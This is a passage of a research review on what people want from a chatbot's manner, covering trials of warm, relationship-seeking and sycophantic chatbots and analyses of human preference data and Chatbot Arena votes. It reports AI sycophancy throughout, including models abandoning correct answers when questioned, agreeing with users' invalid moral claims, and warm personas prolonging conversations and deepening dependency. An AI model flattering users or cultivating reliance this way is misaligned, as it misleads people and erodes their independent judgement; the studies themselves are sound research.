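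Liu and Sundar found something similar when they added one sentence of sympathy or empathy before the same health advice. People who read the conversation found the chatbot more caring when it expressed sympathy or shared the user's feelings, but the added sentence had no overall effect on people who talked to the chatbot themselves. People may have clear ideas about which manner suits which occasion, yet pay little attention to manner once they need an answer. If so, results from sliders on a demonstration chatbot will overstate how much the task matters.

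An average effect of zero can hide opposite reactions. Li and colleagues describe an experiment by Chattaraman and others in which a shopping assistant for older adults either kept to the task or added small talk and encouragement. The friendly manner made no difference on average, but it made people with little internet experience feel more overloaded and experienced people feel listened to.

People don't always want more empathy when the subject is personal. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) reports a pilot study of chatbots that coached people to exercise. To the researchers' surprise, people gave the version without empathy higher median ratings for enjoyment and satisfaction, although they found the empathetic one easier to use. The empathetic version expressed empathy in every message and generally wrote longer replies. That may have been too much, and a coach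 that sympathised only after a missed run might have done better.

The most direct evidence against an effect of topic comes from the choice study by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which topic made no detectable difference to people's choices. But all 500 participants discussed a problem in their own lives, so the study could not detect a change like Ana's, whose preference differs much more between personal problems and debugging than between her grief and her divorce.

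The study could also have missed a fairly large difference. If half the participants had discussed one kind of problem and half another, the gap between the groups in the share choosing the sycophantic chatbot would have a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. The true gap would have to be about 12.5 points for the study to detect it 80% of the time, and larger if there were more than two kinds of problem. The result therefore makes it unlikely that people want agreement about one kind of personal problem and argument about another, but smaller differences are possible, and the result doesn't apply to coding or shopping.

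People do seem to like agreeable chatbots for some impersonal subjects. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss social media moderation, the four-day week and a ban on single-use plastics, each with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, two were sycophantic to different degrees, and one had no special instructions.

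In Naveed and Fain's study, people gave the accuracy-first version of the chatbot 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version. They were also less satisfied with it than with the ordinary version (3.76 against 4.41). Neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the ordinary one, which resembles Schwardmann's finding that people did not prefer a chatbot more sycophantic than usual. The ordinary version already tended to side with users, agreeing with their stated opinions 72% to 80% of the time in tests where a neutral model would score 50%. But the study's instructions changed the chatbot's tone as well as its agreement, so people may have disliked the way the accuracy-first version disagreed with them.

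Naveed and Fain also had another 198 people draft two emails, one complaining about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and get feedback from one of the same four versions of the chatbot. People who used the accuracy-first version added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 9 for the ordinary version, but the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably. The paper reports ratings of the chatbot only for the policy discussions, and nobody did both tasks. Someone who resents being contradicted about plastic bags might welcome blunt feedback on an email, but no experiment has yet given the same people agreeable and critical chatbots for both kinds of task.

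## How the preference changes over weeks and years

Most experiments on a chatbot's manner last less than an hour, but people may use the same chatbot for months. Over that time, what they say they want, how much they enjoy the chatbot, and how much they seek it out can change independently. For example, someone could say in a survey every year that they want plain answers, find an affectionate chatbot a little duller each week, and still open it every evening.

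### Stated wishes after two years

In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries each wrote a few sentences for the PRISM data set about how their ideal AI model should behave. About 22 months later, in September 2025, 530 of them returned for *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an experiment comparing four chatbots. Afterwards, the researchers showed each person their old answer and asked whether it "still represents my preferences"; 488 (92%) agreed or strongly agreed.

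The researchers then asked people to edit their old answer until it matched their current preferences, and 248 (46.8%) changed something. Only 42 people had not endorsed their old answer, so at least 206 edited an answer they had just endorsed. Those who edited inserted, deleted or replaced 121 characters on average, about the length of a sentence. Some only corrected spelling, while others softened a rule or added a request about tone, such as being friendlier or more formal.

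People's experience of chatbots had changed much more. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of the group using one daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3%, and the share who had never used one fell from 19.4% to 2.1%. Taken at face value, the 92% means that more experience with chatbots hardly changed what people wanted from them.

However, the procedure made agreement likely. People like to be consistent, so participants who saw their own words again had a reason to stand by them. They may also have forgotten what they wrote, and might have written something quite different from a blank page. The survey statement was worded in only one direction, and some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey. Leaving the answer unchanged was also easier than editing it at the end of a session that lasted 52 minutes on average.

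Many answers were also easy to endorse because they asked for accuracy, honesty, politeness and freedom from bias, which few people would reject in any year. A fairer test would have people write a new answer before seeing the old one. Researchers could also show people a stranger's answer and ask whether it represents their preferences. If 80% said yes, the 92% who endorsed their own would be much weaker evidence of stable preferences.

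Kirk, Liu and colleagues also used a language model to identify themes in the answers, which they sorted into 20 groups. Only the wish for personalised guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% of people to 49.8%. Politeness, humour and emotional expressiveness, and views on whether a chatbot should seem human showed no significant change. But 282 people left their answers unchanged, so more than half of the 2025 texts were identical to the 2023 ones, which limited how much the totals could change.

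The panel is therefore reasonable evidence that few people reversed their general wishes, but weak evidence that the details of those wishes stayed the same. It also doesn't show whether people who got the kind of chatbot they wanted kept enjoying it.

### Adjusting a chatbot's friendliness in steps

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied enjoyment over time by giving people chatbots that were relationship-seeking to different degrees. The most relationship-seeking version joked, expressed emotion, claimed to have its own experiences and showed a personal interest in the user. The least relationship-seeking version was cold and formal.

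The researchers controlled this by adding a steering vector, like the praise direction in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, to a model's internal activity. They used Llama-3.1-70B, whose inner workings are open to researchers, and built the vector as follows.

1. Three language models wrote thousands of test conversations. Each came with two possible replies to the same message, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding.
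2. Each layer of Llama represents a message as lists of numbers. The researchers added another list, v, to these numbers at layer 31.
3. They adjusted v, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more probable and relationship-avoiding ones less probable. Subtracting it had to do the opposite. Suppose adding v makes the first reply twice as probable as before and the second half as probable. Dividing 2 by 0.5 gives 4, and the training adjusts v to raise this ratio.
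4. During a conversation, they added λ × v, where λ sets the strength. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual, at λ = 1 it is strongly relationship-seeking, and at λ = −1 it is strongly relationship-avoiding.

A written instruction to be friendly would have been simpler than steering, but users can override it. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while a strongly steered Llama shifted by less than 0.25. In a separate study of 297 people, higher values of λ made the chatbot seem steadily more relationship-seeking without making its replies noticeably less coherent.

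The vector that changed the model's friendliness also changed its sycophancy. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. The main trial used a slightly narrower range of λ, but its friendlier chatbots were probably more agreeable too. People who tired of them may have been tiring of the agreement as well as the emotion.

### Four weeks with the same chatbot

The trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, and 1,996 of them had at least one conversation. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot with λ set at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Participants talked to the same chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed their feelings and personal lives, and the other half debated UK policy with a chatbot that argued for each proposal. Half had a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations.

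After each conversation, people rated the chatbot from 0 to 100. Over the month, the two relationship-seeking versions averaged 7.4 points higher than the two relationship-avoiding ones for being engaging and 5.4 points higher for being likeable. Average helpfulness ratings differed by only 0.2 points.

Appeal peaked at a friendliness level of λ = 0.5 and was lower at λ = 1. Among Rahman and Desai's trip planners, the moderately expressive version also did best overall. Kirk and colleagues suggest that chatbots put people off when they claim human experiences or show a lot of emotion, because people don't expect this from a machine. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that the median 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as Llama at λ = 0.28. Ordinary chatbots were therefore already fairly close to the most appealing level. The exact peak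 is uncertain, though, because the trial tested no values between 0 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 1.

The advantage of the relationship-seeking chatbots shrank over the month. Users rated them 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding chatbots in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth. About half of this change came from a fall in the relationship-seeking chatbots' ratings, of 0.17 points per session, and the rest from a rise in the relationship-avoiding chatbots' ratings, of 0.19 points per session.

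When people come to like warm chatbots less over time, psychologists call it habituation, meaning that a response weakens as its cause is repeated. But slightly more than half of the change in preference came from people growing to like the cooler chatbots more. First impressions can therefore lead people to overestimate how much they will like a warm chatbot later and underestimate how much they will like a cooler one.

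The pattern is hard to explain by disappointed users leaving the trial. About 91% of participants stayed to the end, and dropout rates were similar across chatbots. Ratings of helpfulness also stayed steady, so people were not becoming harsher or more generous in all their ratings.

The subject of conversation had a similar effect. In the first session, people who discussed personal matters found the chatbot 2.6 points more engaging than those who debated politics. This gap shrank by about 0.2 points per session, and over the whole month there was no reliable difference. The mood boost from a relationship-seeking chatbot also shrank.

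These ratings still don't show which chatbot people would choose after a month. Each person used only one and may have come to judge it by what they expected from it. Someone used to a formal chatbot might rate it highly, then switch as soon as they tried a friendlier one. To find out, researchers would have to offer people several chatbots at the end of the month, as Ibrahim and colleagues did after a few minutes of conversation.

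### Liking a chatbot less but wanting it more

Psychologists who study motivation distinguish between liking, the pleasure people get from something, and wanting, the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually go together, but a person may keep checking a social media feed long after it has stopped being fun.

Kirk and colleagues measured liking with the daily ratings of how engaging and likeable the chatbot was, and wanting with a weekly question about how sad people were that the week's conversations had finished. Sadness averaged 6.0 points higher with the relationship-seeking chatbots than with the relationship-avoiding ones. It rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, and faster with the relationship-seeking ones.

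Most of that rise came in the last week, when the question may have meant something different. In earlier weeks, people could expect to talk to the chatbot again on Monday, but now they were about to lose daily access for good. Some may also have been sorry to see a paid study end, but that would apply equally to every version of the chatbot, so it can't explain why sadness rose faster with some versions than with others.

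To test behaviour, the researchers let people choose at the end between leaving and spending a little more time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% said goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as in a companion study where people had talked to a chatbot only once. The researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two studies, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. Goodbyes were most common at λ = 0.5 but also fairly common with the coldest chatbot, so relationship-seeking chatbots as a whole did not reliably get more goodbyes than relationship-avoiding ones.

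The researchers checked whether liking and wanting diverged within individuals by fitting one line to each person's daily liking and another to their weekly sadness. They then grouped people by whether each line rose or fell.

| Liking | Sadness at parting | Share of people | Researchers' name for the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | 45.2% | Aligned engagement |
| Fell | Fell | 18.1% | Aligned disengagement |
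| Rose | Fell | 13.8% | Decoupled satiation |
| Fell | Rose | 23.0% | Decoupled dependency |

Across all five versions of the chatbot combined, 59% of people came to like theirs more over time. So although average liking for the relationship-seeking chatbots fell, many people enjoyed theirs more. Differences in how people's tastes change could matter as much as differences in their initial tastes, but a single-session experiment can't detect how tastes change.

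The name "decoupled dependency" makes the last pattern sound more serious than the method can show. The method grouped people by the direction of each line, regardless of its steepness, so someone whose liking fell by one point while their sadness rose by one point is in the same group as someone who came to dread losing a chatbot they no longer enjoyed. Fitting the lines this way also pulls each person's slope towards the average. Since sadness rose on average, people whose answers showed no clear trend would tend to be classified as becoming sadder.

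Liking fell for about 41% of people and sadness rose for about 68%. If liking and wanting were unrelated, about 28% of people (0.41 × 0.68) would show both changes. The actual share was 23%, which means that liking and wanting tended to move together.

Comparing people who were randomly assigned different chatbots gives better evidence. Wanting the chatbot more while liking it less was about four percentage points more common among people given a relationship-seeking chatbot than among those given a relationship-avoiding one. It was about nine points more common among people who discussed personal matters with a relationship-seeking chatbot than among those who debated politics with a relationship-avoiding one. A relationship-seeking manner therefore seems to raise the risk of this pattern, but most people given such a chatbot did not show it.

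### How use changes what people want

People who used a relationship-seeking chatbot for a month also said they were more likely to seek companionship from AI in future than people who used a relationship-avoiding one. The difference was 5.8 points out of 100, after adjusting for their answers before the trial. In the companion study, 1,506 people had a single session, and the chatbot's manner had no detectable effect on this answer a month later.

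The relationship-seeking chatbots also moved people 14.5 points towards seeing their chatbot as a friend rather than a tool, although the average person still saw it as more of a tool. This shift appeared by the end of the first week and then held steady. Cox and colleagues had linked the wish for a conversational or factual chatbot to whether people see it as a companion or a tool. The trial shows that the chatbot people use partly shapes this view, so the view isn't simply a fixed trait that explains their preference.

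These changes can be consistent with the stability in *PRISM-X* because people can keep the same general principles, such as honesty and politeness, while becoming more open to a chatbot as a companion. The 2023 answers were also about AI models in general, and the people who wrote them had not spent the intervening months using a randomly assigned chatbot.

People also started with different attitudes. Before the two studies, Kirk and colleagues asked everyone how sociable, warm and human-like their ideal AI assistant would be, and what they thought of human-like AI generally. Based on the answers, they classed 44% of people as sceptics and 56% as enthusiasts. Adjusting for this division did not change the main results, but finding out whether liking changed differently in the two groups would take a separate comparison.

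### Growing and fading feelings of being understood

In the choice study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who chose the sycophantic chatbot differed most from the others in how often they gave feeling understood as a reason. The two largest trials had conflicting results on whether this feeling lasts. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, ratings of feeling understood fell by 1.7 points out of 100 each week across all versions of the chatbot. They fell faster with relationship-seeking chatbots, although these still made people feel more understood on average.

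Ibrahim and colleagues found the opposite in their three-week study of 1,364 American adults. They randomly assigned people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to a group with no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed a personal topic in each of 12 sessions, choosing from 16 prompts. The prompts focused on questionable decisions, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, where automatic agreement could do harm.

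People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood from the start than people with the neutral one. This feeling grew slightly in both groups over the three weeks, but faster with the sycophantic chatbot. No other measure taken after each session rose. Mood and certainty, for example, stayed flat or declined slightly, which is closer to what happened in the British trial.

In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version had no information about the user, another had a memory of earlier conversations, and a third had information from a questionnaire. Over time, people felt closer to all three versions and found them more useful and competent. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points a session, or 0.6 points over the five days, to an average of roughly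 4.5. It rose no faster with the versions that had more information about the user.

| | Kirk and colleagues | Ibrahim and colleagues | Akbulut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 20 in four weeks | 12 in three weeks | 5 in five days |
| Difference between chatbots | Relationship-seeking | Agreement with the user | Knowledge of the user |
| Topics | Personal matters or UK policy | Questionable personal decisions | Relationships |
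| Question about understanding or closeness | Once a week | After every session | After every session |
| Trend | Understanding fell | Understanding rose with the sycophantic and neutral chatbots | Closeness rose |

One explanation is that people tire of emotional display but not of agreement. A chatbot may become less convincing if it keeps claiming to have had experiences like the user's, whereas each new problem gives it something new to agree with. Ibrahim and colleagues varied only the chatbot's stance, so their users did not face a growing display of friendship.

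But this can explain only part of the conflict. In the British trial, understanding fell even with formal chatbots, and in the American one it rose even with a neutral chatbot. The chatbots' manner made the trends steeper, but something the chatbots within each trial had in common must have affected whether understanding rose or fell.

The difference in topics is the most likely explanation. Everyone in the two studies with rising scores discussed personal matters, whereas half the British participants debated policy. Someone who argues about taxes for four weeks with a chatbot that always takes the same side has little reason to feel better understood. British participants who discussed personal matters did feel 3.5 points more understood on average, but this average doesn't show whether their scores rose or fell over time.

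The timing of the questions may also matter. Kirk and colleagues first asked about understanding at the end of the first week, after five conversations. If people quickly came to feel understood and then slowly lost the feeling, the five-day study would have measured only the rise and this trial only the decline. Timing can't explain the American trial, where the feeling kept growing for three weeks. The questions also differed, because the British score combined feeling understood with feeling connected and believing that the chatbot was aware of one's thoughts. People may stop believing the last of these as they learn how a chatbot works.

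Memory is a less likely explanation. The American chatbots had no memory of earlier conversations, yet users still felt increasingly understood. In the British trial, memory made no difference to how much people enjoyed the chatbot. The choice of model could matter more, since GPT-4o and a steered version of Llama may differ in how well they keep a conversation interesting.

Earlier studies don't settle whether people grow more attached to a chatbot over time. According to *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Croes and Antheunis found that people became less attracted to a chatbot as a social partner over seven five-minute conversations in three weeks. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes a study by Skjuve and colleagues in which users of the companion app Replika developed deeper relationships with it over time. Croes and Antheunis assigned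 people to a chatbot, but the Replika users had chosen theirs, so the Replika study is likely to make lasting attachment look more common than it would be among people in general.

A trial could separate these explanations by varying both friendliness and agreement, keeping the topic the same and asking identical questions after each session. For now, the strongest evidence that users feel more understood over time comes from conversations about personal problems, and the strongest evidence of habituation comes from a chatbot that acts like a friend.

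### Whether people come back

Paid participants have a reason to return to a chatbot whether or not they like it, so trials like these are a poor test of how often people would choose to use one. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on an actual service. In December 2025, Agnes AI, a Singapore-based platform, randomly gave 9,586 new users either a warm, empathetic and engaging persona or a concise, neutral one. Both personas used the same model and could do the same things, such as answering questions and making images or slides.

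Over 18 days, users with the warm persona started 8.1% more sessions and exchanged 24.2% more rounds of messages. But the average user had only 1.7 sessions, so the 8.1% increase is about 13 extra sessions per 100 people. Most of the extra messages may also be weak evidence of preference, because a chatbot told to be engaging can prolong a conversation by inviting more replies, even from people who would rather finish.

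Whether people come back is a better sign of what they want, and the warm persona increased return visits most among those who came for company. People whose first message was social or emotional had 49.4% more later sessions with the warm persona. The increase was 12.2% for people who first asked for a task, and there was no significant change for those who first asked for information.

Later in the 18 days, the warm persona had a larger effect on how many sessions people started and a smaller effect on the total time they spent. This resembles what happens when people keep wanting something they enjoy less. But shorter use can also mean people have learned to get what they need quickly, and nobody asked these users how much they enjoyed the conversations.

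In the American trial, Ibrahim and colleagues asked people each week how inclined they were to seek advice from their chatbot and from those close to them. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one narrowed the gap by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. The effect appeared early and persisted. Feeling understood by the chatbot statistically accounted for 59% of it, while feeling more certain did not explain it. The desire for a chatbot's advice can therefore rise within days and then level off, unlike sadness at parting, which grew steadily in the British trial.

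In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) searched 95,000 messages from the American trial for requests that left a personal judgement or decision to the chatbot, such as whether to end a relationship. People with the sycophantic chatbot made more of these requests, so a chatbot that agrees with its users may encourage them to leave more decisions to it.

People who already use chatbots for company tend to keep doing so. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of social chatbots twice, with 439 answering both times. Those who used chatbots more for companionship and disclosed more about themselves at the first survey also tended to do so at the second. In a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, summarised in *The User-In-Context Framework*, people who trusted the chatbot more and felt more drawn to it at the start became more dependent on it.

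Frequent use does not prove that people approve of their habits. Cheng and colleagues also analysed about 140,000 messages that 52 people donated from their chat histories. Over time, these people had asked a chatbot for a judgement or decision in a growing share of their personal questions, and they had underestimated how often they did so. When the researchers showed them the results, many were surprised and unhappy, and said they intended to do it less.

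## What user ratings and votes reward

Developers train chatbots on preference data, so the chatbot a person gets used to depends partly on other people's choices. If raters usually pick the reply that agrees with the user, the chatbot will learn to agree, even with users who would rather hear objections.

The best-known evidence that raters reward sycophancy comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The chatbots gave a text more positive feedback when the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and they often gave up correct answers when the user questioned them. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Developers had trained all five chatbots using human feedback, so the researchers examined whether raters'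 choices were part of the cause.

They took 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a data set in which crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, had picked the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was friendlier, more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices:

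P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃

For each feature, φ is 1 if reply A has more of it, −1 if reply B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight α measures how strongly raters favor the feature. The strongest features raised a reply's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%, a weight of 0.24.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors of which reply won, but truthfulness also helped. If both had a weight of 0.24, a reply with both advantages would win 62% of the time, while a reply that matched the user's beliefs better than its rival but was less truthful would win 50% of the time.

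This is evidence that raters reward agreement, but not that they reward sycophancy, because the user may have been right. A reply also matches the user's preferences if it is short because the user asked for that.

Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 common misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two replies to a user who held one of them. One reply corrected the user and explained the error, and the other agreed convincingly. The crowdworkers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot.

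The experiment could understate or overstate how much users prefer agreement. The crowdworkers were judging someone else's mistake, so their pride was not at stake, and people who held the belief themselves might have liked the correction less. But the crowdworkers could not look anything up, and the agreeing reply was the best of 4,096 attempts by a model, so it was probably more persuasive than ordinary sycophantic replies.

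The reward model for Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained partly on human choices, favored agreement more often. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored the agreeing reply above the explained correction 45% of the time. It scored agreement above a bare correction in 95% of cases, although that may partly reflect a preference for fuller answers. Some forms of sycophancy increased while Anthropic used this reward model to train Claude 2. But Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before that stage, so earlier training must have contributed too.

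### Agreement with users who are right or wrong

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, considered whether the user was right. This Bhattacharjee works at Meta and is not the researcher who had office workers set a chatbot's manner with sliders. The team used three sets of human choices: HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors enter a request and vote for the better of two replies from unnamed models. For Community Alignment, paid raters in five countries chose among four replies.

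The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each data set and kept those in which the user made at least one claim, which left 41,783. A language model then scored each reply from 0 (strongly challenging the claim) through 3 (neutral) to 6 (explicitly validating it).

Their main measure is the win–loss margin, which is the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was more agreeable than the other, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. In HH-RLHF, the margin is 35.5 − 24.9 = 10.6 points. The last column of the table excludes comparisons in which both replies were equally agreeable.

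| Data set | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred reply less agreeable | Margin | More agreeable reply wins, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

When two replies differed in agreeableness, raters in Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable one as often as raters in HH-RLHF did. The overall margin is smaller in Chatbot Arena only because more of its pairs were tied. Raters in Community Alignment had almost no preference even when the replies differed.

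A preference for agreement is harmless if the user is right, so the next table splits the margins by the kind of claim. "Contested" claims have substantial evidence or expert opinion on both sides.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about facts | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
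| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters in all three data sets preferred replies that agreed with valid claims, as they should. They differed most over invalid claims about morals or relationships, such as a user's bad justification for how they treated a friend. Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured replies that agreed with these claims, while Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred replies that didn't.

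The researchers reported a margin only if it was based on more than 100 comparisons. A margin based on just over 100 would have a standard error of about 7 points, so the −2.3 could easily be chance, but the +23.4 is unlikely to be.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also counted replies that agreed when they should have objected, and replies that objected when the user was right. In Chatbot Arena, when only one of the two replies agreed wrongly, voters preferred it about 55% of the time (it was the preferred reply in 10.9% of all comparisons and the rejected one in 8.8%). When only one reply objected wrongly, voters preferred it only about 26% of the time (2.2% and 6.3%). Some of these voters' apparent taste for agreement is therefore a reasonable dislike of being contradicted when they are right. In HH-RLHF, the two faults had about equal effects.

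Users' openness to disagreement also affected the results. When Chatbot Arena's users made a valid claim and their wording suggested they didn't want to be challenged, they favoured agreement by 21.8 points, compared with 13.4 when they seemed open to disagreement. When open users made an invalid claim, they slightly favoured being corrected, by 3.5 points. We would expect this if people who ask for objections mean it. But open users still favoured agreement by 13.8 points when their claim merely lacked support. A person's wording may also reflect their mood or the subject as much as a lasting preference.

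All of these figures depend on a language model's judgement of which reply is more agreeable. Margins were also positive in every data set when two other models judged the replies, ranging from 7.1 to 10.2 points in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and from 1.5 to 3.4 in Community Alignment. But any two of the three models agreed on only 54% to 61% of individual pairs. Random mistakes pull a margin towards zero, so the true preferences could be somewhat stronger than reported.

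The results weaken the simple explanation that chatbots flatter people because raters like flattery. Raters' choices could still be a cause, because even a modest preference could have a large effect in training, and the researchers did not train any models on those choices. Sycophancy may also have other sources. The same paper found that automated judges can reward agreement, and that giving a chatbot a profile of its user can make it agree more.

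### Why the data sets disagree

The data sets differ in much more than who did the rating, so the contrast over invalid moral claims may not mean that Chatbot Arena attracts people who like to be told they are right. The details of Community Alignment in the next table come from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, by Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), and the description of Chatbot Arena's voters comes from *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, by the economist El Hadi Caoui (2025).

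| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 115 crowdworkers | Website visitors, including many researchers, engineers and early adopters | 3,603 paid and trained raters in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India |
| Task | Pick the more helpful reply | Vote for the preferred reply | Pick the reply that best fits one's own preferences, values and interests |
| Subjects | Mostly facts | Whatever the visitor asks | Everyday requests and matters important to the rater |
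| Replies | Two | Two, usually from different models | Four from one model, most of them written to express diverse values |

The contrast could be because people who visit a website to test chatbots enjoy agreement more than people recruited to resemble each country's users of generative AI. Language doesn't seem to be the reason. In the English part of Community Alignment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found an overall margin of 0.7 points, even smaller than in the full data set.

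The instructions might also matter. Community Alignment told its raters to rely solely on their own opinion and ignore what the company might value. This should have encouraged raters who privately liked being agreed with to choose responses that agreed with them. But raters also had to pass attention tests and explain some of their choices in writing. Being agreed with is an awkward reason to give an employer, so having to explain their choices may have made raters more careful.

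The settings also differ. A Chatbot Arena visitor who asks whether they were right to cut off a sister may have a real quarrel in mind, and voting takes little effort. Community Alignment's raters also discussed things that mattered to them, but they were paid by the hour to do so and may have needed reassurance less at the time.

Finally, the raters could only choose among the replies they saw. Zhang and colleagues prompted one model to write replies expressing diverse values because ordinary replies were too similar to reveal people's differences. A rater might, for example, choose a reply that fits their religious beliefs over one that agrees with them more. In Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable reply may come from a newer model that is also better in other ways, and voters may have chosen it for those other qualities.

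Since these all changed together, comparing the data sets can't show which caused the difference. Community Alignment's American raters all followed one set of instructions, yet they favoured agreement with invalid factual claims by 10.1 points and disfavoured agreement with contested claims about the user's character or abilities by 14.2 points. To separate the causes, researchers could show the same pairs of replies to website visitors and paid raters, and randomly assign the instructions within each group.

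### Cheerful replies and emojis on Chatbot Arena

Voters on Chatbot Arena also favor a cheerful tone, which a chatbot can have whether or not it agrees with the user. Arena, the company that runs the site, ranks models by these votes and examined how much tone affects the ranking.

Arena used a language model to sort the tone of each chatbot's replies into five levels, from very negative to very positive, ignoring what the user had written. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic, excited and encouraging, and "neutral" meant calm and factual. Arena also counted emojis. It then added tone and emoji count to a statistical model that already accounted for length and formatting, to estimate how each chatbot would rank if style made no difference.

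Suppose a cheerful chatbot beats a plain one in 60% of votes. Its odds of winning are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If cheerfulness alone would give an otherwise equal chatbot 64% of the votes, it multiplies the odds by 64/36, or about 1.78. Without that advantage, the cheerful chatbot's odds would be 1.5/1.78, or about 0.84, so it would win only about 46% of votes and rank below the plain one.

Arena's adjustment lowered the rank of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, while Claude 3.7, which had a more subdued style, rose noticeably. Positive tone still helped when the analysis left out formatting. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral replies lost to every other tone except negative.

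In user votes, very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time and beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Arena suggests this is because some users ask a chatbot to "roast" them and are disappointed by a half-hearted insult.

Before the Llama model's ranking fell, Meta had advertised its high Chatbot Arena score when releasing Llama 4 in April 2025. The score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the model Meta released to the public. Arena's analysis suggests that this version owed part of its success to its manner. Anyone who chose Llama 4 because of the score got a different chatbot from the one voters had liked. Developers can also test unreleased models privately on the site, so they can find out which manner wins votes before they settle on one.

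Arena warns that its analysis is observational. More cheerful models may also give better answers, so some of the votes credited to tone could be for quality. Caoui partly addresses this in a preliminary analysis of votes from 2024 and 2025, adjusting for each model's scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. Voters still preferred positive replies to neutral ones and strongly disliked negative or tentative replies. The dislike of tentative replies could encourage developers to make chatbots sound more certain than they should.

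Neither analysis separates warmth from flattery. Caoui's examples of positive wording include "insightful question", a compliment that may be undeserved. Users who vote for a positive reply could therefore be responding to its friendliness, praise or enthusiasm.

Caoui also found that voters' tastes differ mostly over style, including tone, length, formatting and ease of reading. People valued replies from more knowledgeable models for every kind of request, but the style they preferred varied with the request. Complex language was an advantage in mathematics and coding but usually a disadvantage in practical advice. A single ranking averages over these differences and gives the most weight to people who vote often on a site for chatbot enthusiasts.

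### Ratings that express no settled preference

All of these analyses assume that raters prefer the replies they pick. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that this is often untrue. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual method of training a chatbot with a reward model based on people's choices.) The paper draws on decades of survey research showing that people will answer questions they have no opinion about. In a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart.

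Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in PRISM, the 2023 data set whose participants later returned for *PRISM-X*. They found 683 cases in which one person rated two nearly identical exchanges on a 100-point scale. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 cases (19.9%). In 44 of those 136, the request, reply and model were identical, and the researchers sorted these 44 cases by the most likely reason for the change.

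| Likely reason | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | A reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 |
| Preference made up on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
| Misunderstanding or carelessness | 4 | A reply that only repeated the request got 47 and 1 |
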